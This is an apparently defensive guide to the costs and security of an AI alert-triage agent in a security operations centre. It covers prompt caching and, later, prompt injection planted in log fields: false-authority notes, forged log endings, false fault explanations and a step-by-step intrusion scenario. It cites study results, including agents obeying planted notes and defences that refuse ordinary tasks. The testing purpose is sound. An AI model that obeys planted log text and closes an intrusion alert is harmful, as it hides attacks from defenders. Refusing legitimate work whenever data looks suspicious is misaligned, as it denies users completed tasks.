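Prompt caching lets vendors avoid most of the repeated processing. After a reply, they keep the key-value cache for a limited time and reuse it if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. This suits agents because each call repeats the previous one and adds text only at the end.

Of the 294,000 input tokens per alert, only 41,000 are new, and the other 253,000 repeat input from earlier calls. The first call adds 8,000 new tokens and each of the other eleven adds 3,000. If caching cuts the price of a repeated token to a tenth of the full price, the input costs as much as about 66,000 full-price tokens (41,000 + 25,300). If writing new tokens to the cache costs an extra 25%, the total rises to about 77,000, which is 74% less than without caching.

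Current discounts are often larger. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, a re-read token costs a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Both add 25% for the shortest storage period, five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Google charges a tenth on Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus an hourly fee for stored tokens that comes to about a dollar a day in this case.

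The table shows the cost of processing 2,000 alerts a day at these list prices from late 2026, assuming the model writes 500 tokens in each call, or 6,000 per alert.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Re-read price per million | Daily bill without caching | Daily bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $5,184 | $1,502 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $5,184 | $1,401 |
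| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $2,592 | $751 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $1,296 | $376 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $0.075 | $486 | $145 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $65 | $21 |

The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. On Opus 5.5, output costs $240 a day, which is 9% of the bill without caching and 32% with it. A firm that already uses caching should therefore also look at how much its agent writes, including any reasoning, which vendors bill as output.

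Measured savings vary more than this calculation suggests. Lumer and colleagues ran a web-research agent with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions in 40 sessions for each model and caching method. As a baseline, they prevented any reuse by putting a random identifier at the start of the prompt. The best caching method for each model cut costs by 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exclude the cost of first filling the cache. Newer models have larger discounts, so they may save more.

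Lumer and colleagues recommend caching only the stable instructions. In their tests, caching everything hardly changed the cost and delayed GPT-4o's first token by 9%. Fixed instructions made up most of their agent's input, but two thirds of the fictional firm's input comes from earlier steps. On Opus 5.5, caching only the first 8,000 tokens would raise the firm's daily input cost from $511 to about $1,700.

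### Keeping the opening unchanged

A changed token near the start of the prompt makes the cache useless for everything after it. Common causes are a timestamp, a session number or a tool list that varies between calls. At Anthropic's prices, a cache that never matches costs more than no cache, because the firm pays the 25% surcharge every time. The firm's input on Opus 5.5 would cost $2,940 a day instead of $2,352.

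The software should therefore put tool descriptions and instructions first, then the standing context, then the alert, and finally the results of each step. The 03:10 timestamp belongs with the alert. If the software deletes an old log result from the middle of the transcript, the model must reprocess everything after it.

Different alerts can also share a cache. The firm receives an alert every 43 seconds on average, so a shared opening will rarely go unused for the five minutes it takes to expire. If 7,500 of the first 8,000 tokens are the same for every alert, sharing them saves $72 a day on Opus 5.5.

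Sharing also means that price is no longer the decisive objection to loading the whole inventory. Without caching, the 200,000-token inventory would add about $18,600 a day to the input bill on Opus 5.5. If it sits at the start of every prompt and stays in the cache, it adds about $930 a day. Loading it may still be a bad choice because models read long inputs less reliably. The cached inventory would also have to stay fixed for hours at a time, so the agent should still look up recent changes separately.

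Caching also creates a privacy risk. A request that matches the cache gets its first token sooner, so someone who can send requests to a shared cache may be able to tell whether another user has sent the same text. Lumer and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of 17 providers in which Gu and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind. A firm that runs its own model should keep separate caches for teams with different access rights.

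### How long an investigation takes

Caching reduces the time a model takes to read its input, but not the time it takes to write its output. On hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, Qwen3-32B would take about 11 seconds to read the last call's 41,000 tokens without a cache, and about one second with the first 38,000 cached. The gain was much smaller in Lumer and colleagues' tests, where the best caching method for each model made the first token arrive 6–31% sooner. The wait for the first token also includes time spent on the network and in the vendor's queue, which caching does not reduce.

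At 100 tokens a second, writing 6,000 tokens takes another minute per alert, and the agent also waits for each tool. When each step depends on the last, the steps must run in order, so adding hardware doesn't speed up a single investigation much, though it lets the firm investigate more alerts at once.

### Reusing passages in any order

Prompt caching rarely helps with retrieved passages that appear in a new order. A token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so they can be reused only when that text is identical. If one alert retrieves the backup runbook followed by the escalation policy, and the next retrieves them in reverse, the model must process both again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARIC* that long agent instructions have a similar problem when they contain details about one user or project.

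Software can instead process each passage by itself, store its keys and values, and join the stored pieces when a request needs them. It can correct the token positions, but the model has processed each passage without the others, which matters when an answer depends on several passages. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheWeave*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one set of multi-hop questions. The model scored 80.0 when it read the passages normally and 2.5 when it used the joined pieces. Two earlier methods raised the lower score only to 59.5 and 64.5 by recomputing 20% of the tokens with the full text available.

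CacheWeave first trains the model to work with separately processed passages. It then trains a small selector that picks which blocks of tokens to recompute for each question. With 5% of the tokens recomputed, accuracy averaged 1.6% lower than with normal reading, and was 8.3% lower in the worst of twelve combinations of model and task. With 24,000 tokens of passages, the first token arrived 13.9 times sooner on Qwen3-32B and 16.1 times sooner on Gemma4-12B.

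Selecting and recomputing tokens can remove much of the speed-up from reusing stored pieces. In one test with 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B took 25 milliseconds to read a question using the stored pieces. An earlier method, ProphetKV, added another 43 milliseconds to select tokens and 46 to recompute them, which reduced the speed-up from 14 times to 3.1 times.

DARIC avoids this selection step and needs no training. Its rules are to favour the first tokens of each passage, recompute more of them in later passages, and include the last tokens of the input. The first two are based on tests in which stored keys and values differed most from normal ones at the start of a passage and in later passages. DARIC produced the first token 1.1 to 4.5 times faster with little loss of quality.

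These methods are mainly for firms that run an open model on their own machines, since vendors' caches only work when prompts start with the same text. They also take a lot of storage. The text of the 100,000 passages above takes up about 160 megabytes, but their keys and values from Qwen3-32B would take more than 10 terabytes. Storing these makes sense only for passages that recur often, such as common runbooks. Log results and change tickets are mostly new for each alert, so there is little to reuse. Triage also depends on linking facts from several records, which is where plain reuse did the most harm. The firm should therefore test accuracy on its own alerts first.

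### Reading less

A firm can also shorten the input. The table shows several changes, each made separately to the cached case on Opus 5.5. The cost shown for the summary includes writing it.

| Change | Input tokens per alert | Cost per day | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 294,000 | $511 | |
| Five fewer passages of 500 tokens from the first search | 266,500 | $476 | Evidence in the missing passages |
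| Tool results shortened so that each step adds 2,000 tokens | 228,000 | $379 | Fields and log lines that the software leaves out |
| The same lookups in four groups | 122,500 | $443 | The chance to choose each lookup from the last result |
| A 300-token asset profile in place of three lookups | 182,700 | $383 | Freshness |
| A 2,000-token summary of the first six steps | 224,000 | $582 | Details missing from the summary |

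With caching, token counts are a poor guide to cost. Grouping the lookups removes 58% of the input tokens but only 13% of the cost, because it removes re-reads of cached tokens, which are cheap. Shortening the tool results removes fewer tokens but saves more money, because some of those tokens would have been new rather than cached. Grouping also makes the agent faster, and it is safe for names already in the alert.

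Summarising costs more than it saves in this case. The model has to read the transcript once more and write 2,000 tokens at the higher output price, while the text it replaces would have been cheap to re-read. Having Claude Haiku 5.5 write the summary would instead save about $40 a day. Summaries are more useful in much longer investigations, especially when the transcript is close to filling the context window. They can also omit an important detail, such as "withdrawn at 17:00". The software should keep the full results outside the model so the agent can reopen them, and should copy ticket statuses and record numbers into the summary unchanged.

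It is also not worth cutting passages just to save money. The five passages cost only $35 a day, and in Cadet and colleagues' tests models missed evidence when they received too few. But removing irrelevant passages can raise accuracy.

An asset profile is a short summary of facts about one host or account, prepared before any alert arrives. The profile for BKP-07 could list its owner, the importance of the systems it backs up, the accounts that normally use it and the date it first appeared. Ordinary software can fill in most of this from the inventory each night without calling a model. The profile should leave out the status of change tickets, which the agent still has to read live.

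Agents can also save steps by reusing an earlier plan. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes this method, which cut total time by 27% on one workload. Extracting keywords and generating the stored plans made up about 1% of the total cost, although each plan took about four seconds to generate. The "check before use" field in the backup record has a similar purpose. If it reduces an investigation from twelve calls to four, the agent reads 50,000 tokens instead of 294,000. However, the agent may repeat the checks that settled the last case and overlook something new.

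### Smaller models and slower service

With caching, a full investigation costs about 38 cents on Opus 5.5 and one cent on Haiku 5.5. If Haiku investigated every alert, closed 60% of them and passed the rest to Opus, the daily bill would fall from $751 to about $322.

This arrangement is worthwhile only if it saves more than the cost of the attacks Haiku closes by mistake. If it misses an extra 5% of the firm's ten daily attacks, it saves about $860 for each additional attack missed. An intrusion into a payroll database could easily cost far more. A small model did well with the AIDA procedure, but the firm should let a small model close only the types of alert on which it has matched the large model in the firm's own tests.

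The small model can also gather the facts and leave the decision to the large one. If Haiku makes the twelve calls and passes 5,000 tokens of findings to Opus, which makes a single call, the daily bill is about $145. Opus then receives only what Haiku selected, which may leave out relevant facts. The software can reduce this risk by adding the exact ticket and inventory records directly to Opus's input.

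When a Haiku prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much for every token in the request, including cached ones. A 200,000-token inventory would therefore cancel much of Haiku's price advantage.

Providers also charge less for slower service. Anthropic and Google halve their token prices for batch jobs. OpenAI discounts background requests on several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, by 30% if they may take up to two hours and by 40% if they may take up to eight. Such delays do not suit urgent triage. If a single call took eight hours, the 03:10 alert might have no answer until 11:10, and a twelve-step investigation could need twelve such waits.

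Batch processing suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising documents for the index or testing a new triage skill on old alerts. If Haiku wrote profiles for 5,000 assets each night, reading 3,000 tokens and writing 300 for each, the nightly cost at batch prices would be little more than a dollar.

### Screening what the agent reads

Many defences against prompt injection need extra computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 41 defences found up to October 2025. Of these, 33 add computation and 18 do so by calling another language model. Wang and colleagues also measured eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The table shows five of them, with the undefended agent at 100%:

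| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, which mark where untrusted text starts and ends | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Task Shield, which checks that actions serve the user's task | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| MELON, which runs each step again with the user's request hidden | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Tool Filter, which restricts the available tools | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against rules | 79% | 104% | 111% |

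The last two seem to save time, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to early refusals. Progent's success rate on tasks with no attack fell below 30%. A comparison of compute use should therefore count only completed tasks.

If MELON's ratios applied to the fictional firm, the daily bill for Opus 5.5 with caching would rise from $751 to about $1,460. The increase could differ because the undefended agent in the test read only about 4,500 tokens per task.

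Checking incoming text with a separate, cheaper model costs much less. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks text in two stages. First, 14 small scripts look for known attack patterns, which takes about a hundredth of a second and uses no tokens. If none finds anything, the system makes two simultaneous calls to a language model. Both calls begin with fixed instructions, which the vendor can cache, and end with the text to be checked. The model writes only a one-line verdict and a confidence score.

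| Check | Time per text | Charge per text |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | under 0.1 s | none for tokens |
| CAITLYN | 2.1–2.5 s | $0.0003–0.0004 |
| One call to a language model as judge | 3.7–5.0 s | $0.0007–0.0008 |
| The same judge with four examples | 4.7–6.8 s | $0.0008–0.0010 |

In a separate run, CAITLYN took 5.2 seconds and cost $0.0010 per text. Liang and colleagues attribute the longer time to heavier load on the service, but load alone would not explain why the charge was about three times as high. A firm should budget for the higher figure.

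Each of the firm's investigations brings in 11 tool results, which adds up to 22,000 a day. Checking them all would cost between $7 and $22 a day, and somewhat more if the logs are longer than the test texts. Checking five passages in every result separately would cost between $34 and $110 a day. The delay is more noticeable, because 11 checks in a row add about 25 seconds to an investigation, or nearly a minute at the slower speed. The software can check passages from the same search in parallel, so checking them separately doesn't have to take longer.

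Reviewing false alarms may cost the firm more than the computation. CAITLYN flagged 2.8% of harmless texts in the main test. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 600 of the firm's results a day, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need ten hours. The rate on security logs could well be higher, because they often quote real attacks.

The firm can avoid some repeated checks by screening documents when it adds them to the index. At CAITLYN's lower price, checking all 100,000 passages once costs about $30 to $40. After that, the firm needs to check only new or changed passages, though it should screen the whole index again whenever the detection rules change. Live tickets and log results still need checking each time the agent reads them. This estimate covers only the price of screening, not whether it catches enough attacks.

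CAITLYN can also write new detection scripts after it misses an attack. In one experiment, 77 attempts used about 2.2 million tokens and produced four usable scripts. By default, the system waits an hour between attempts and makes at most ten a day, so that an attacker cannot run up the bill by sending a stream of new attacks.

The triage agent needs a similar limit. None of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey protects availability, for example by stopping text that sends an agent into an endless loop. If planted text keeps the fictional firm's agent working for 50 calls instead of 12, the agent reads about 4.1 million tokens, 14 times the normal amount. Even with caching, the input cost on Opus 5.5 rises from 26 cents to $1.56 per alert. A limit of 20 calls would cap that cost at about 46 cents. An agent that reaches the limit should pass the alert to an analyst, because closing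 it would let an attacker hide an intrusion by triggering the limit.

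## Testing against instructions hidden in logs and alerts

An intruder may be able to get an alert closed by planting one sentence in a log, if the agent reads it during triage and acts on it. The intruder does not need to exhaust the agent with endless calls. How often such a sentence works depends on the model, the type of text and what else the agent reads, so a firm has to test this on its own system.

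### Why models confuse evidence with instructions

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. The same remedy isn't available for prompt injection, because a language model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.

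The software inserts markers to show where the operator's instructions end and a tool's result begins, and vendors train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens. The model has learned to treat text differently on either side of them, though nothing forces it to, and on some inputs it doesn't.

Triage adds a difficulty because the agent's data is supposed to change its verdict. The agent should close the 03:10 alert if the ticket system lists a change as approved, but not if the same words appear in a user name. To tell these cases apart, it needs a record of the text's provenance, meaning where the text came from, who could have written it and when.

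An attacker can plant a command in a log or alert, such as "mark this event as harmless", or false evidence, such as an invented reason why the event is harmless. A model that never obeyed commands in its data could still accept the false evidence.

### What outsiders can write

Most attackers of AI agents have to get their text into a web page or document that the agent will later open, but a security operations centre (SOC) already collects text from attackers in its logs. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the same request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it, since the server logs both.

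| Field in the log | How an outsider fills it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Requested web address, browser identification, form contents | Sends a request to a public website | None |
| Sender name, subject and other email headers | Sends an email | None |
| Looked-up internet name | Makes a machine look up a name of their choice | Usually control of a machine inside the network |
| User name and domain in a failed logon | Enters them at a logon prompt | None for public services, a foothold in the network for internal servers |
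| Name of the connecting computer | Chooses the name of a machine they control | A foothold in the network |

Other fields are safer. The server itself writes the time of an event, its own name and the result code.

Failed actions are especially useful to attackers who want to plant text in logs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that systems record errors in detail, usually including what the user sent, so that staff can find the cause. On a test social network, their tool sent 120 requests and left planted text in 29 log records.

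The fields also hold more text than expected. LevelBlue's tester read that Windows limits user names to 20 characters, then tried to log on with a 120-character user name and a 120-character domain. The event log kept all 240 characters. He reported this to Microsoft, which decided it did not need an immediate fix. In his demonstrations, three models summarised a web log, a remote-logon log and a Windows log. All three summaries gave a false source address he had planted, and the third also named the payroll workstation as the source of a failed logon. These single demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

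In the 03:10 case, suppose that the infrastructure team has withdrawn the ticket and that an intruder controls BKP-07 and has the password for svc-backup. The attack could go like this:

1. At 03:06, the intruder tries to log on to the finance database's server with an invented user name. The name is a sentence that reads like a note from the infrastructure team about approved work.
2. The logon fails, and the server records the name exactly as it arrived.
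3. At 03:10, the intruder logs on as svc-backup, and the SIEM raises the alert.
4. The agent searches for everything BKP-07 did in the past hour, and the failed logon is among the results.
5. The planted note is now in the context window, and the software sends it again with every later call.

An agent that reads the live ticket will find that the note is false. It should also recognise that a sentence in a user-name field is strong evidence of an attack. But an agent may never look up the ticket if it accepts the note as an answer.

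### False notes in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes GPT-4o-mini's output when it reads security logs. They tested 48 conditions, which combined four types of planted text, four defences and three tasks. For each condition, they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing, and added planted text to one field of each attack entry.

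The types of text were:

- direct override, which orders the model to ignore its instructions;
- false authority, which imitates a note from a SOC administrator or team lead;
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log and a verdict that follows it;
- disguised encoding, an order made to look like encoded data.

The first defence condition had no protection. In the second, the software labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the labels, left out the filter and restricted the output to a few fixed answers.

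Direct overrides never made the classifier label an attack harmless, even with no defence. Vendors have probably trained models against such well-known phrases. False authority hid 68% of attacks from the undefended classifier, and forged structure spoiled 96% of undefended summaries. The spoiled summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down and rarely called it harmless outright, so software that looks for the word "harmless" would miss nearly all of them.

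Averaged over all types and tasks, success fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages make the risk look smaller than it is, because they include disguised encoding, which never worked, and direct overrides, which rarely did. An attacker would use whichever type works best, as in this table:

| Task | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
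|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Even with the best defence for each task, the most effective text worked in 17–35% of cases. On classification, fixed answers did worse than labels alone. Fixed answers limit what the model can write, but only after it has read the false note. Each rate has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so the small differences in the table are not reliable.

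These results come from one small, old model reading artificial logs, so the percentages should not be applied to a current agent. The model also had no tools, so it could not check a false note against a ticket, and the attacker could not revise a text that failed. The ranking of the tasks may hold up better than the rates. A summary lets the model decide what to omit, and readers of the summary cannot see what is missing.

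Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would fool the undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real figure was zero. A firm should therefore test the model it uses, and retest whenever that model changes.

### False explanations of a fault

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that maintain online services by reading telemetry, working out the cause of a fault, and proposing or carrying out a repair. The attacker was an outsider who could access only the public website and wanted the agent to choose a repair that would weaken the system. The harmful repairs were adding a software source the attacker controlled, going back to a version with known flaws, and loosening a security setting.

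The attacker first causes errors on the website. These errors put the planted text in the logs and can also raise the alert that starts the agent. The agent then looks for a cause and a repair. The planted text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggests the harmful repair as the solution, without telling the agent to ignore anything.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials covering three applications, two agent designs, two models and the three repairs. The attack succeeded in about 90% of them, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. It succeeded least often, about 80% of the time, against the application that recorded outsiders' text only as part of web addresses, where the encoding garbled it.

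They then replaced the false explanation with ten standard injection phrases, in the setting where the attack had been easiest. None of the phrases worked, and in about half of these runs the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. A firm that tests only with well-known phrases could wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

A human reviewer may not catch the false explanation either. The agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, and these made the explanation look like the result of a real investigation.

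Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to SOCs but did not test this. The rate could be lower in triage. A repair agent has to produce a repair, which favours a ready-made one, while a triage agent can always answer "needs investigation". But "authorised activity" is a common, routine explanation for an alert, so a false one would not stand out. Both models also date from before mid-2025. A later section covers AIOpsShield, the defence Pasquini and colleagues propose, and other remedies.

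### Reaching the model and changing its answer

Planted text in a log does nothing unless the agent retrieves it. The chance that an attack works is therefore a product:

chance of success = chance that the agent retrieves the text × chance that it then obeys

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* (2026) reports a test that measured retrieval separately. A simulated attacker hid an instruction in the browser-identification field of a web log. The system retrieved log entries and asked a model to summarise suspicious events. The attack succeeded if the summary included an instruction for analysts to contact the attacker's email address. Five small open models, mostly from 2024, were each run 50 times in each of nine conditions. The attack succeeded in 362 of the 2,250 runs (16.1%).

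| Log entries | One planted entry | Several planted entries | One planted entry worded like a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

The zeros have different causes. With 50 entries and one planted entry, the search retrieved the planted text every time, and no model obeyed it. With 100 entries and one planted entry, the search never retrieved the text, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have obeyed it. A firm that recorded only the final outcome would count both as successful defences, but a small change to the search could undo the second.

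The retrieval rates the report gives for these larger logs are all either 0% or 100%, which suggests that each condition repeated the same search on the same logs. If so, 250 runs of the models test retrieval only once. The table is therefore poor evidence that a log of 50 or 100 entries is safe in general.

The 60.4% is also likely to be too high for a well-built system, because the software placed the log entries among the model's instructions and did not warn the model that they might contain planted text. Differences between models are hard to interpret. Phi-3 Mini followed the planted instruction least often, in 2.4% of runs, but a model that is bad at following instructions would also score well on this test.

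The ten-entry result still matters for triage, because a good search narrows millions of events to a handful. At the fictional firm, a lookup of everything BKP-07 did between 03:00 and 03:10 might return six lines, all caused by the intruder. The chance that the agent retrieves a planted instruction is then close to 100%, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the agent obeys it. Removing irrelevant passages may also make a planted line more prominent, so the firm should test for this effect before it shortens its search results.

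### How current models do

Current models resist planted instructions far better than the models tested in these three studies. Most of the published rates come from a benchmark that hides instructions in material agents read, made by the security company Gray Swan. The July figures are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The December figures are from Gray Swan's own tracker, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

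| Model | Published | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December figures may not be comparable, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now lists version 2.0 of the benchmark, but the differences within each group are still large. A firm can run Nemotron and Kimi on its own machines, so a SOC that chooses one of them to keep its logs private may accept a much higher risk of injection.

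In OpenAI's own measurements, reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks made directly in the conversation but 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. Nearly 3% of the hidden attacks therefore succeeded, which is the relevant figure for logs.

How often attacks on a model succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without added safeguards.

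The success rate also depends on the attackers. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 0.5% of those on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for single attempts on the same model in Gray Swan's benchmark, which used attacks Gray Swan rated as very strong. Many of the contest attempts were presumably poor, and an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success.

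Other tests give much worse results. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models on 147 attack scenarios based on office work, and every model failed most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks and reports successful attacks even on Gemini 4 Carbon. Both tests come from vendors with an interest in showing that agents need protection, but they also give agents longer and more realistic work than short tests do, so the higher attack success rates can't be dismissed as marketing.

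The types of attack that worked on GPT-4o-mini have not disappeared. Reco, another security vendor, planted a forged internal note in a customer record and asked Claude Fable 5 to use the record. The model had instructions to treat such fields as data, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. This is a single case, though the note closely resembles the false ones in Pandey and Bhujang's logs. In the iAfrica article, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions, which is close to forged structure.

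Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the log attacks on a current model. Gray Swan's contest used email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and similar systems, so a SOC can't assume that a 2% rate applies to its own agent.

### A low rate and many attempts

Attackers can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

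1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Sending 100 web requests costs almost nothing.

Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
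| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

One reason is that an average mixes easy and hard targets. If one of 100 agents obeys every planted instruction and the other 99 obey none, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt on each agent and still 1% after 100 attempts on each.

A large set of test attacks may also contain only a few distinct tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection. At worst, new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 27.5% against the other copy. The researchers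 think that both tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection did not cover more kinds of attack. If a model has learned to resist a trick, 100 rewordings of it will probably fail too.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than if each were independent. In the same study, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the best-defended models. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on as many as 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the share of working attacks that also work on another model at 15–50%. An intruder could therefore develop a text on a rented model first, making their first attempt on the real target much more likely to succeed than the average one.

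An attacker outside the SOC cannot see the agent's verdict and has to infer it, for example from whether a stolen account still works the next morning. Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the SOC notices 5% of the failures and then blocks the attacker. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is at most about 17%, however many attempts they plan. The firm should therefore measure how often its agent reports planted instructions as well as how often it follows them.

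The number of successes an attacker needs depends on their aim. An attacker who wants an agent to leak a file needs one success, but one who wants to hide an intrusion that sets off three alerts needs the agent to close all three. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all three will succeed one time in a million. But if the same text, read by the same model, works on all three alerts or on none, the chance is still 1%. If the agent stores the text in memory, one success can also affect later sessions.

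### How common planted text is

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google first used software to look for typical phrases, then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place, and had people check the results. Searching for phrases alone was not enough, because most matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

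Most of the real examples were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few examples were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and looked like individual experiments. The number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

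Google gives no total, so the study doesn't show what share of pages contain such text. It also left out most social media and could miss unusual wording. False explanations of the kind Pasquini and colleagues used would be hard to find this way, since they contain none of the typical phrases.

Security logs also differ from public web pages in that an intruder can write directly into a chosen company's logs, rather than planting text on a page and waiting for an agent to visit. A firm can estimate how often intruders plant text in its logs by searching 90 days of them for user names, browser identifications and computer names that contain several ordinary words in a row. Few legitimate values do, apart from known browser strings.

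The estimate also helps judge a screening tool. If two tool results a day contained planted text, the roughly 600 daily false alarms estimated for CAITLYN would mean about 300 false alarms for each real case.

### Testing the firm's own agent

The test should run on a copy of the SIEM and the ticket system, so that a successful attack does no damage.

1. Find the fields that outsiders can fill. A tester enters a unique, harmless string in every public form, request header and logon prompt, then searches the SIEM for it. Pasquini and colleagues use this method to set up their defence.
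2. Select confirmed past attacks that the agent should escalate, and restore the records to their state at the time.
3. Make several copies of each alert. One stays unchanged, and each of the others gets one type of planted text: a direct override, false authority, forged structure or a plausible false explanation.
4. Run every copy several times and save the agent's input, searches, verdict and report.
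5. Have a person rewrite the texts that failed and try again, because a fixed list soon becomes a test of whether the model recognises the list.

The test needs unchanged copies of the alerts because the agent misses some attacks even without planted text. If it closes 3 of 100 unchanged attack alerts and 9 of the same 100 with a false explanation added, the planted text accounts for about six of the nine closures.

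| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Planted text in the context window | Whether the search retrieved it |
| Alerts closed, compared with unchanged copies | Whether it changed the verdict |
| Attack missing from the summary or played down | Harm that the verdict alone can hide |
| Planted text reported to analysts | Whether a failed attempt exposes the attacker |
| Harmless alerts with quoted attack text escalated | Whether the agent overreacts |

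The last measure is needed because an agent can resist attacks by stopping work whenever its data looks suspicious. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, an agent protected by the detection tool PromptGuard finished only about 16% of its users' tasks. In a SOC, an attacker could exploit this behaviour to flood analysts with escalated alerts.

Some risk remains even if every test attack fails. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a firm needs about 300 independent tests with no successful attack. Rewordings of one trick are not independent tests, so the firm should report results by technique and by alert as well as in total.

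For the 03:10 alert with the withdrawn ticket, the agent should escalate, cite the ticket's status and point out the odd user name. If it escalates without mentioning the user name, its verdict is right, but an analyst might not learn that the intruder is writing to the agent.

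## Testing against instructions planted in knowledge bases and memory

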